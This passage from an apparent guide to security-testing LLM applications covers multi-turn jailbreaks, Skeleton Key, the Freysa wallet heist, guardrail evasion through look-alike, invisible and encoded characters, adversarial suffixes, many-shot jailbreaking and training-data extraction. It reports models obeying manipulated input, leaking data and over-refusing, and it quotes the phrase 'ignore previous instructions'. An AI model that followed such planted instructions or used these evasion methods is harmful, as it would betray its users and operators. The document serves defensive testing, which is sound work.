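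The researchers automated the attack and ran it on 50 harmful tasks, with ten runs per task and up to ten rounds per run. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, and at least once on 98% of tasks. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. The best competing method averaged 40.0% on GPT-4 and 42.4% on Gemini Pro. These models are now outdated, but the gap between the average and "at least once" figures is still a good reason to report both.

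A smaller experiment by Russinovich and colleagues suggests how the build-up works. They tried to get Llama 2 to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "Sure" rather than the "I" of "I cannot". The probability of "Sure" was 99.9% after two questions about the history of swearing, but 17.3% without the first question. It fell below 1% when the final request named the word instead of referring back to the model's own text. A model's earlier replies strongly affect what it writes next, even though they have little or no authority in the ranking of channels.

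Refusals affect later replies too. When the target refused, the automated attack deleted the refused question from the conversation and tried another, which probably helps the attacker. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a study of multi-turn attacks in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. The comparison was observational, so harder requests may account for part of the difference.

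Defences that work on single messages can fail over a whole conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a 2025 paper, examined circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to break off its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had found that single-message attacks against this defence succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks, which are multi-turn, succeeded 54.2% of the time, as scored by a judge model that sometimes overcounted successes.

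However, a jailbreak does not always need a long conversation. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five conversations against each of three models. The attacker succeeded in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, one with GPT-5.2 and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the GPT-5.2 success needed a second message. Fifteen conversations are too few to establish a rate, but they are a reason to check whether the first message would have been enough.

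Jordan's experiment shows how unevenly human techniques carry over. The door-in-the-face technique reverses foot-in-the-door, so the requester asks for too much, gets a refusal, then asks for less. In the original field experiment on people, 50.0% agreed to the smaller request, against 16.7% when asked for it directly. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 requests for a critical opinion about some kind of institution. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan also tested requests that models had refused in public benchmarks. Many of these were for usable instructions or code, and no model showed a significant gain on them. Testers can take ideas from psychology, but they have to measure the effect on each model.

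### Is a jailbreak privilege escalation?

Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as privilege escalation, the second of seven stages in an attack. One point in favour of this comparison is that a jailbreak crosses a deliberate boundary by getting the model to do something its developer trained or instructed it not to do. Brodt and colleagues concede that a model has no user accounts or root access in the usual sense. They use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities it already has.

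In June 2024, Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* described an attack that seems closer to gaining root access than most jailbreaks are. The attacker asks the model to add to its safety rules so that it answers every request and puts a warning on anything harmful. In tests in April and May 2024, seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus, accepted the change and then answered direct requests on subjects from explosives to self-harm. Microsoft noted, however, that the attack gives no access to another user's data and no control of the system. The attacker must already have legitimate access to the model and gains only answers it would otherwise refuse to give.

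GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key when the request came from the user, but complied when the same text was in the system message. Developers can write the system message, but users of most products can't. It therefore worked somewhat like a privileged account, and an attacker who could write to it had more power than one who could only imitate it.

Root access also applies to the whole system, whereas many jailbreaks work on only some subjects. A universal jailbreak comes closer to root access. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines one as a technique that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The failed searches roughly indicate the minimum an attacker would have to spend to find one.

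Brodt and colleagues' comparison fits best when a model's refusal is the only thing protecting a real permission, as with Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. Its developers set it up in November 2024 as a public game and instructed it never to give the money away. Players paid for each message they sent to try to get the money. After hundreds of failures by other players, one got the agent to transfer the whole prize, about $47,000. The winning message was written to look like the start of a new session and falsely described what the agent's payment tool was for.

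Freysa could already send the money, and only the model's judgement prevented it, so the winner needed no stolen password or new account. In a system built this way, persuading the model to act has the same effect as gaining permission. The game exposed the money on purpose, but a company could make the same design choice by accident. If the email assistant can open every mailbox in an office and only an instruction in its system prompt restricts it to the user's own, anyone who persuades it to ignore that instruction gains an administrator's access.

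In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. They told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A con artist might use the same mix of pretext and small requests on an employee. The comparison with privilege escalation is less exact here, because these methods gave the operators no extra rights in Anthropic's systems. They gained rights on the victims' computers, which the model helped them break into.

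Most jailbreaks are therefore closer to social engineering than to privilege escalation. The comparison with privilege escalation is still useful as a warning about agents, because it prompts developers to check which permissions depend on the model refusing. The espionage case also shows why training models to refuse more often is a poor general solution. Real security testers ask for the same work, so a model that refused everyone claiming to be a tester would fail them, and an attacker could still invent a different story.

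### Training that ranks instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give less weight to a claim of authority that arrives through the wrong channel. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, regardless of who wrote it, and proposed training them to give priority to instructions from higher-ranked sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model deployed as a maths tutor, which the developer has told not to give away answers. If a student asks for just the answer, the model should offer a first step instead.

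Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, taking the most trusted source first. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For the email assistant, the system prompt first rules out every response that sends mail without the owner's request. The owner then asks for a summary in French, which leaves only French summaries. If a fetched email contains an instruction to forward the meeting notes, none of the remaining responses would carry it out, so the model ignores it.

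Taken literally, though, the rule would let a request in an email narrow the set further. For example, a request to leave one invoice out of the summary doesn't conflict with anything the owner said, so the rule would allow it. Ranking fetched data last is not enough, because it needs to have no authority at all.

Guo and colleagues trained the behaviour on tasks simple enough for a short program to mark, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word. An attacking model wrote a message meant to make the trained model break the rule, tested it, and revised it based on the results. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the trained model for keeping to the rule. As the trained model improved, the attacking model had to find better messages, so the training examples got harder.

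When the researchers trained GPT-5 mini this way, the average share of responses that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The trained model also did better against fake system messages. When its system prompt contained a written safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, which suggests that what it learned from PINs also applied to more serious matters. On ordinary chat tasks, however, it won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

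Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and adjust their attempts as they went. Attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. Adding a second model to check the answers lowered the success rate to 7.1%. An attacking model trained specifically against the improved version also succeeded more often as its training continued. The training makes attacks harder, but someone willing to make fifty attempts still has a fair chance of success.

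Later tests show large differences between models. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. The configurations followed the higher-ranking instruction in 32.9% to 97.8% of conflicts, weighted by type. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. Several resisted unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the language or facts of an answer, which is where the literal rule has its gap. Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), for instance, builds them from pairs of text-processing instructions.

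The instruction hierarchy can stop a user from posing as the developer, but it can't establish whether the user's claims are true, even if the model ranks sources perfectly. A real doctor and someone pretending to be one both write in the user's channel, so the source of the message doesn't help the model tell them apart.

### Testing roles, conversations and permissions

Testers of the email assistant need to run whole conversations, because a request that fails as an opening message may succeed as the eighth. They should also send the final request alone in a fresh conversation, to see whether the build-up mattered. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists what a report on such tests should state: the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker could see hidden policy signals, whether each trial started afresh, and whether success meant one harmful reply or a completed task. If the product lets users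 edit or delete messages, some trials should use that feature, because it can remove a refusal from the context.

Human and automated judges have to read each reply to the end. In a small sample of the harmful answers that Franco's judges had unanimously confirmed, about a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing and then gave the user what they had asked for. A judge who read only the opening lines would have counted many of these attacks as failures.

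To test claimed roles, the tester sends the same request with and without the claim. The owner might ask the assistant to show a colleague's messages, once with no explanation and once claiming to be an administrator. The tester repeats each version many times. The choice of baseline also matters. In Jordan's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when asked directly, 13.8% after refusing a larger request (the door-in-the-face technique), and 0.3% after answering a harmless question. The technique made compliance less likely than asking directly, but it would appear to work if compared only with the harmless question.

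A separate test should bypass the model. The tester logs in as an ordinary user and sends the mail system the commands the assistant would send if an attack on it succeeded, such as one to open a colleague's mailbox. The system should reject the command because the account has no right to that mailbox. If it runs the command, the company has relied on the model to enforce a permission, and better refusal training would only make the flaw harder to reach. Checking the logged-in account's permissions in ordinary code fixes the flaw, because nothing typed into the conversation can change the result.

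Every attack in the test set also needs a legitimate counterpart, to catch over-refusal, where a model turns down requests it should fulfil. An administrator whose role the login system has confirmed should be able to do an administrator's work through the assistant, and an owner who writes thrillers should be able to get a summary of an editor's notes on a murder scene. Guo and colleagues included such cases in training by making harmless requests look forbidden, for example by asking for a password that the system prompt had described as not confidential. When they left these tasks out, the model's safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613, a loss that a test of safety alone would have missed.

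## Filter evasion and adversarial inputs

Many systems use one program to check an input and another to act on it. If the two interpret the input differently, an attacker can write something that the first passes as harmless and the second carries out as an attack. Security specialists call this filter evasion and know it from antivirus scanners and web firewalls. It also happens when a guardrail screens the text going to a language model.

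### How scanners and firewalls miss attacks

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described the problem in systems that monitor network traffic. Such a monitor copies the packets of data travelling to other computers and searches them for strings known from past attacks. To do this well, it has to predict how each computer will treat each packet, but some computers accept damaged packets that others discard. An attacker can therefore add packets that the monitor accepts and the receiving computer discards. The extra characters break up the suspicious string in the monitor's copy, but the attack reaches the computer intact. Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial monitors, and all were vulnerable.

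Jana and Shmatikov found the same weakness in antivirus scanners in 2012, in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*. Before a scanner can look for a virus, it has to work out the file's type and where its parts begin and end. Jana and Shmatikov took simple, well-known viruses and altered only the descriptive data around them. They found 45 alterations that worked, and all 36 scanners missed some infected files that ordinary applications could still open. Fixing this through better parsing is slow, because a scanner would have to match the behaviour of every application, including its bugs.

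Web firewalls check requests on their way to a website. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) also kept the attack unchanged and altered the request around it. In one example, a request contains two conflicting descriptions of how it is divided into parts. The firewall follows one and the website follows the other, so the attack sits in a part that the firewall never examines. They found 1,207 distinct bypasses, affecting four of the five firewalls they tested. They counted a bypass only if the website's software could still read the request and recover the attack from it. Without that condition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as successes, because firewalls let through many malformed requests that no website can use.

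The simplest case is look-alike characters in web addresses, where the filter is a person reading the address. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate numbers for the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic one, though they look the same in most fonts. In 2001, Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher registered a version of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters. A person would have seen the familiar name, but a browser uses the character numbers to find the site, so it would have opened a different one.

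### A small filter in front of a large model

Guardrails have to screen every message, so companies have a reason to keep them small and cheap to run. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested some with 86 million and 184 million weights, while chatbots usually have billions. Developers also train guardrails on different data, so the main model may understand a disguised instruction that the guardrail was not trained on in that form. Antipov (2026), in *Маленький ИИ говорит «безопасно», большой видит команду. Check Point раскрыла технику PuzzleMask*, reports an extreme example from the security company Check Point, in which a filter classified a text as harmless but a powerful model interpreted it as a clear instruction. If this happens because the main model is more capable, upgrading that model without changing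 the filter can widen the gap.

Hackett and colleagues sent 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks to six guardrails, first as written and then with the characters changed in each of twelve ways, such as added accents, look-alike letters and upside-down text. The table shows the share of attacks that each guardrail missed, with the results for changed text averaged over the twelve methods.

| Guardrail | Injections missed, original text | Injections missed, changed text | Jailbreaks missed, original text | Jailbreaks missed, changed text |
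|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Under 1% | 70% | 0% | 73% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
| NeMo Guard | Not tested | Not tested | 13% | 73% |

The guardrails from Meta and Vijil were almost perfect on the original text, but their performance dropped the most when the text changed. They had probably learned to recognize attacks by their usual appearance, which works poorly once someone alters the letters. Protect AI's second version hardly got worse on average, though it still missed most text hidden inside emoji or invisible characters. The 77% attack success rate against the first version overstates the effect of the alterations, because that version already missed 62% of the injections in their original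 form.

These figures measure whether attacks get past the guardrail, but not whether the model behind it follows them. Hackett and colleagues checked that some changed prompts still worked, but they did not measure how often, and they list this as a limitation. By the standard Akhavani and colleagues applied to firewalls, an attack that the guardrail misses is only a possible bypass until someone shows that it works on the model.

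### Look-alike and invisible characters

When an attacker swaps in look-alike letters, a person still reads an ordinary word, but a classifier receives rare or unknown tokens that its training barely covered. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect on a classifier that detects AI-written text. Changing 5% of the characters let 13% of the samples escape detection, and changing 20% let 41% escape. Changing more than 20% made almost no further difference. That classifier is not a guardrail, but many guardrails use related models. The language model behind a guardrail may still recover the intended word from the rest of the sentence. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) reports that attacks using letters from other scripts succeeded 58.7% of the time on average against open models.

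An attacker can also spell out a message in Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen. The reader sees only the visible text, and a guardrail may have no training on the hidden part, but the model receives it as tokens. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow hidden instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions carried a hidden instruction to give a different answer, and five models produced 8,308 responses in all.

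With no hint that hidden text was present and no tool for running code, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a code tool, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. When the system prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the most susceptible models followed the instruction 98% to 100% of the time. A stranger who sends an email can't write to the system prompt, and the email assistant has no code tool, so the lowest figure applies to it. If its developer adds a code tool, perhaps to calculate expenses, the assistant may start to follow hidden text that it used to ignore.

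Hackett and colleagues found that instructions written in invisible "tag" characters got past guardrails placed in front of GPT-4o-mini in 90% of injection tests. When Graves tried tag characters on GPT-4o-mini itself, the model obeyed the hidden instructions 0.1% of the time, even counting trials with a code tool and decoding instructions. The two experiments used different hidden text, but they suggest that a filter's miss rate alone is a poor measure of the danger. The danger also depends heavily on the model, since Claude Opus 4 obeyed instructions written in tag characters 43% of the time across all conditions.

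Text can also be hidden in a document's layout, without unusual characters. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF of an algebra quiz. The page showed five problems and an optional challenge, but the file also contained a problem that readers couldn't see. Both assistants recognised that something was odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway. The problem was harmless, but a teacher who checked the printed page would have seen nothing wrong. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found fraudulent emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

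### Encoded text and text in images

Encoding a message in Base64 hides its words from a keyword filter, and a learned classifier may have been trained on few attacks in that form, but a capable model can often decode the message unaided. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* found that encoding attacks carried over between models more than other kinds. The correlation between their success on different models was 0.72, compared with 0.28 for attacks that changed the structure of the text. A tester who gets an encoded instruction past one model therefore has good reason to try it on others.

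Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026) describes how encrypted instructions reached xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. Both models could run code, so they decrypted the text themselves and then treated the result as trustworthy. Grok leaked a user's chat history after an ordinary request to summarise a web page, and Gemini wrote material that it normally refuses to write. A better scanner of static text would not have caught the instructions, because they were unreadable until the model decrypted them. Adversa AI therefore recommends controlling what an agent may do after it has read outside content. By August the attack seldom worked on Gemini, but it still worked on Grok more than two months after Adversa AI had reported it to xAI.

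Words inside a picture get past any filter that receives only text. Many models can read lettering in images, and their safety training may cover typed requests better than pictured ones. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) put forbidden requests into images and got harmful answers from six open models 82.5% of the time on average. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) shows that the problem persists. Damianakis and Psounis treat the image as a means of delivery, because typing the same words would be the same attack. Developers can extract the words and pass them to the text filter, but the extraction software may read faint or distorted lettering differently from the model, so the filter may still miss the request.

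### From altered images to optimised suffixes

Researchers can also have a computer search for an input that makes a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this with image classifiers. Let x be an image and f(x) the label that the classifier gives it. The search looks for the smallest change r that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = t

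Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change. Many of the changes also fooled classifiers with a different design or different training images. An attacker who can't examine the target can therefore practise on a substitute.

The search is harder with text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only give way to a different token. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a way to search for a string of tokens, called a suffix, that goes after a forbidden request. In outline, if q is the request and y is the opening of an answer that agrees to it, the search looks for the suffix s that makes this opening most likely:

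maximise log P(y | q, s) over s

Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to search for suffixes that make a model start its answer by agreeing to the request, because a model that starts by agreeing will probably carry on. They optimised a single suffix for many requests and several models at once. The suffixes looked like random words and punctuation, and some also worked on commercial models whose weights were secret.

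A list of banned phrases doesn't work against adversarial suffixes, because attackers can generate a new one with each search. A filter can instead measure how predictable a text is, since gibberish suffixes are very unpredictable. But tracking codes and part numbers are also unpredictable, so the filter may flag ordinary emails that contain them.

Small open models have remained vulnerable, including the Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained to resist prompt injection. The method is less practical against the leading commercial models because their developers keep the weights private. Attackers can instead send those models readable, persuasive requests, as Franco did, and these also pass a filter that looks for gibberish.

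Optimisation still works well against guardrails, many of which anyone can download. Hackett and colleagues tested eight methods that find the words that most influence a classifier and alter them, for instance by substituting synonyms. The most effective made guardrails miss 46% of injections and 48% of jailbreaks on average. Azure Prompt Shield is closed, so the researchers also ranked the words using Protect AI's open classifier and tried the altered prompts on Azure. With seven of the eight methods, Azure then missed more injections than before, in one case 72% instead of 63%. Keeping a filter's design secret therefore gives only limited protection.

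### Banned phrases, normalisation and classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden strings. Akhavani and colleagues give the example of a firewall rule that blocks any request containing "DROP TABLE", the SQL command for deleting a table. A similar rule for the email assistant might block "ignore previous instructions". It would miss the same instruction reworded, translated or with one letter changed. It would also block a colleague's email that says, "Please ignore my previous instructions, the meeting is at three." SQL commands have a fixed vocabulary, but people can phrase an instruction to a model in endless ways, so a longer list would still be easy to avoid and would block more harmless mail.

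Normalisation means converting input to a standard form before anything checks it. Akhavani and colleagues built a normaliser that enforces the published standard for web requests, and it repaired or blocked every bypass they had found. For text, *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers sequences that should always look and behave the same, such as é written as one character or as an e followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters that share a meaning but look different, such as ordinary and extra-wide versions of a letter. Software can merge equivalent forms of both kinds automatically.

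Standard normalisation leaves the Cyrillic a alone because it is a different letter, so developers need a separate table of look-alikes. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites experiments in which look-alikes defeated detectors of AI-written text at least half the time, but cleaning the text first easily exposed and repaired the changes. For invisible characters, Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage text in Indian scripts and some emoji, and recommends targeting the specific patterns that attackers use. The model also has to receive the cleaned text. If the application cleans only the guardrail's copy, the model acts on text that the guardrail never checked.

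A learned classifier can recognise an attack in wording that was absent from its training data, and a check on the model's output can catch attacks that the input check missed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, combines the two, using classifiers trained on machine-written examples in many styles and languages. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the success rate against a version of Claude fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a later version that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look harmless alone. In the Gemini case, for example, the visible answer was encrypted. But these classifiers target dangerous knowledge, such as help with chemical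 weapons, so they would not stop the assistant from following an emailed instruction to forward someone's meeting notes.

Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when attacks are rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 prompt injections, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real injection, and its owner would soon learn to ignore them. The detection rates from Hackett and colleagues don't measure false alarms, because their test set contained only attacks. A guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

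### Testing the filter and the model together

Testers of the email assistant should start by recording what each component receives. The guardrail may get only the plain text of a message, while the model also gets the subject line, the attachments and any images. Some guardrails also accept less text than the model does, so an instruction near the end of a long email may go unchecked.

The testers can then try each planted instruction on the guardrail alone, on the model with the guardrail switched off, and on the complete assistant. If an altered email gets past the guardrail but the model ignores it, the owner is safe from that email for now. The testers should try it again after any model upgrade or new tool, because either could enable the model to read it. If the model follows the planted instruction whenever the guardrail is off, the company is relying on the guardrail alone and should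 restrict what the assistant can send.

A guardrail's verdict should also stay the same when an email is reworded or reformatted without changing its meaning. The testers take an email that the guardrail blocks, alter it using published methods, and check whether the guardrail still blocks it. They also need to ask the unguarded model what the altered email says, because the result is uninformative if the model can't read the text. They should report each kind of change in a separate row, since an average can hide one method that nearly always works. Testing a fixed set of changes also gives little evidence of how the guardrail would perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Translation into a rare language preserves the meaning too, but the model's own safety training may be limited in that language, so a failure could come from the guardrail, the model, or both.

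Testers should make the same changes to harmless emails and check that the guardrail still lets them through. A guardrail that blocked every message containing Cyrillic letters would catch Cyrillic look-alikes, but it would also block legitimate mail from Russian customers. The harmless set should include the oddities of real mail, such as Hindi text, strings of emoji, order numbers, newsletters with hidden preview lines, and messages from colleagues correcting their earlier instructions. The set also has to be large, because a guardrail that blocks none of 300 harmless messages could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1%. At that rate, an owner who gets a hundred emails a day would lose about one a day.

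## Boundary testing and edge cases

Testers can't send an email assistant every possible email, so they have to choose. Software testers do this by dividing inputs into classes that the program should handle the same way and testing at the edges of each class. Both techniques also help with language models, although a model's edges are much harder to find.

### Input classes and their edges

Suppose the email assistant accepts up to ten attachments per message. Numbers from 0 to 10 form one class, which the program should accept, and larger numbers form another, which it should reject. If the program handles four attachments correctly, it will probably handle five, so one or two tests from the middle of a class are enough. Testers concentrate on the edges, here 0, 1, 10 and 11. If a programmer wrote "fewer than ten" instead of "at most ten", only a test with exactly ten attachments would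 reveal the mistake.

Attackers favour edge cases because developers mostly test typical inputs, so bugs in edge cases survive longer. These bugs can also cause severe damage. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside memory for, say, 64 characters and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. Any extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the program's next instruction. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can take control of the program.

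When a prompt is too long, the software around the model either rejects the text or drops part of it. The dropped part could even be the system prompt if the software doesn't protect it. This differs from a buffer overflow, in which overlong input overwrites memory. The program that runs the model might contain a real buffer overflow, but testers can look for that with ordinary security tools.

A bigger difference is that programmers write the limits of ordinary software, such as the limit of ten attachments, into the code. Developers publish a model's maximum context length, but no document states how many times a model can repeat a word, or in which languages it refuses reliably. Testers have to find such limits by experiment, and a model upgrade may change them. Sinha and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare situations, and they call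 for methods designed to find them.

### A word repeated without end

In July 2023, the researcher Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt made it repeat a word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe asking gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to repeat one word for ever. It did so several hundred times and then diverged, abandoning the task and writing unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was training data, copied word for word. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

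OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. With ordinary prompts, 0.02% of the output matched, and the repeated word raised the rate about 150-fold. A standard privacy test would have missed most of the memorised text. When the researchers gave the model the beginnings of passages it had already leaked, it completed only 3.5% of them, because its later training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

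The failure occurred only with words that form a single token, a boundary nobody had designed. On a related OpenAI model, the probability of repeating such a word once more fell from 90% to below 0.1% after 250 repetitions. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. A tester who treated "any word" as one input class and happened to pick a two-token word would have missed the failure. Even among single-token words, some made the model release training data 164 times as often as others.

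Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the cause in several open models. A model's attention layers determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The first of these layers marks the token that opens a text, and later layers then give it unusually high attention, which seems to help the model write fluently. A long run of one repeated token triggers the same mark. Let Sₙ be a fixed opening followed by n copies of a token x, and let S\* be x alone. As n grows, the opening's share of the influence shrinks towards zero because its length is fixed, so the model's internal representation of the last token in Sₙ approaches its representation of S\*. The model then continues much as if a new text had just begun.

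Divergence doesn't always leak training data. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts of this kind to the open model Llama 2, which diverged in 78% of cases but seldom produced memorised text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 runs and leaked text from 23 training documents. Google repeated the test on its next family of models, which diverged about 59% of the time according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Only about 0.2% of the resulting text was memorised, and much of that was boilerplate. A tester who counted only divergences would have concluded that the newer models leaked more.

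The researchers realised on 31 July that the strange output was training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the standard 90-day disclosure period. Their account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, notes that about 100 million people used ChatGPT each week, yet apparently nobody else had noticed the leak. A few people had found the odd behaviour independently that August but didn't recognise the output as training data.

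The attack on ChatGPT no longer works, but the general problem of divergence remains. A filter that blocks endless repetition stops one exploit but leaves the memorised text in the model. Yona and colleagues showed that some sequences without exact repetition cause the same failure, so such a filter would miss them. They also corrected the mechanism inside the model, which stopped the divergence without harming performance on other tasks.

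### Rare tokens, long contexts and rare languages

Some tokens hardly appear in a model's training data. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) describes how Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found several of these "glitch tokens" in OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to repeat one, a model might insult the user or produce a different word. Many of the tokens came from usernames, computer logs and a mobile game. The leading explanation is that developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's data to become a token but be missing from the model's training data, so the model never learns what to do with it.

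A new tokenizer removes old glitch tokens but can introduce others. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo examined the weights of later models and found poorly trained tokens in many of them. These tokens are one of the few kinds of edge case that a developer can list in advance, since the vocabulary is finite. The company behind the email assistant rents its model and can't examine the weights, so it would have to ask the model's developer for the list.

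Very long contexts allow another kind of attack. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic filled the context with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a real one. Models learn from examples in their context, and these examples taught compliance. Five dialogues had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. If p is the probability of the harmful answer and n the number of dialogues, the results roughly followed a power law:

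−log p ≈ C · n^(−α)

As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks and p rises. Further safety training increased C but barely changed α, so the attack needed more dialogues but still eventually worked. Checking and modifying the prompt before it reached the model was more effective, and in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. These figures are for models from 2024. The attack relies on the model's ability to learn from examples, which developers want to keep, and longer contexts leave room for more examples.

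Languages form input classes too, because safety training covers some much better than others. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful requests. Fewer than 1% succeeded in English, but 79% succeeded in at least one of four languages with little training data, and 53% succeeded in the most effective one. GPT-4 is now old, and some developers train their filters on many languages, so current rates may be far lower. A good result in English doesn't show how a model behaves in Zulu, so a company with Zulu-speaking customers should test its model in Zulu.

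### Runaway computation

Some inputs take far more computing power to process than others of similar length. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for such inputs and raised the energy use of language and image models by a factor of 10 to 200. Models that reason before answering are a newer target. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues placed decoy puzzles in text that a model would fetch. The model still answered the user's question correctly, but up to 46 times more slowly. A planted email could slow an email assistant in the same way, and its owner would notice only the delay.

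Reasoning models remain exposed to this kind of attack as long as their effort varies with the input. The application can limit the damage by capping tokens, time and tool calls. Because these caps are written limits, testers can use ordinary boundary testing. They run tasks just below, at and just above each cap, and check that the assistant stops without leaving a job half done, such as a reply sent to only some of its recipients.

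### Data that changes between check and use

Programs often check something and then act on it. If it changes in between, the check no longer applies. Suppose the owner approves a document in a shared folder for the email assistant to send. A collaborator then replaces the file, and the assistant sends a document the owner never saw.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls each. In 56 of them, a later step relied on information that could have changed since an earlier one. This number counts opportunities for an attack, since nobody carried one out. They then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o:

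- Rewording the user's requests reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected at most 25% of the vulnerable cases.
- Merging the check and the action into one operation shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before taking the second step.

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

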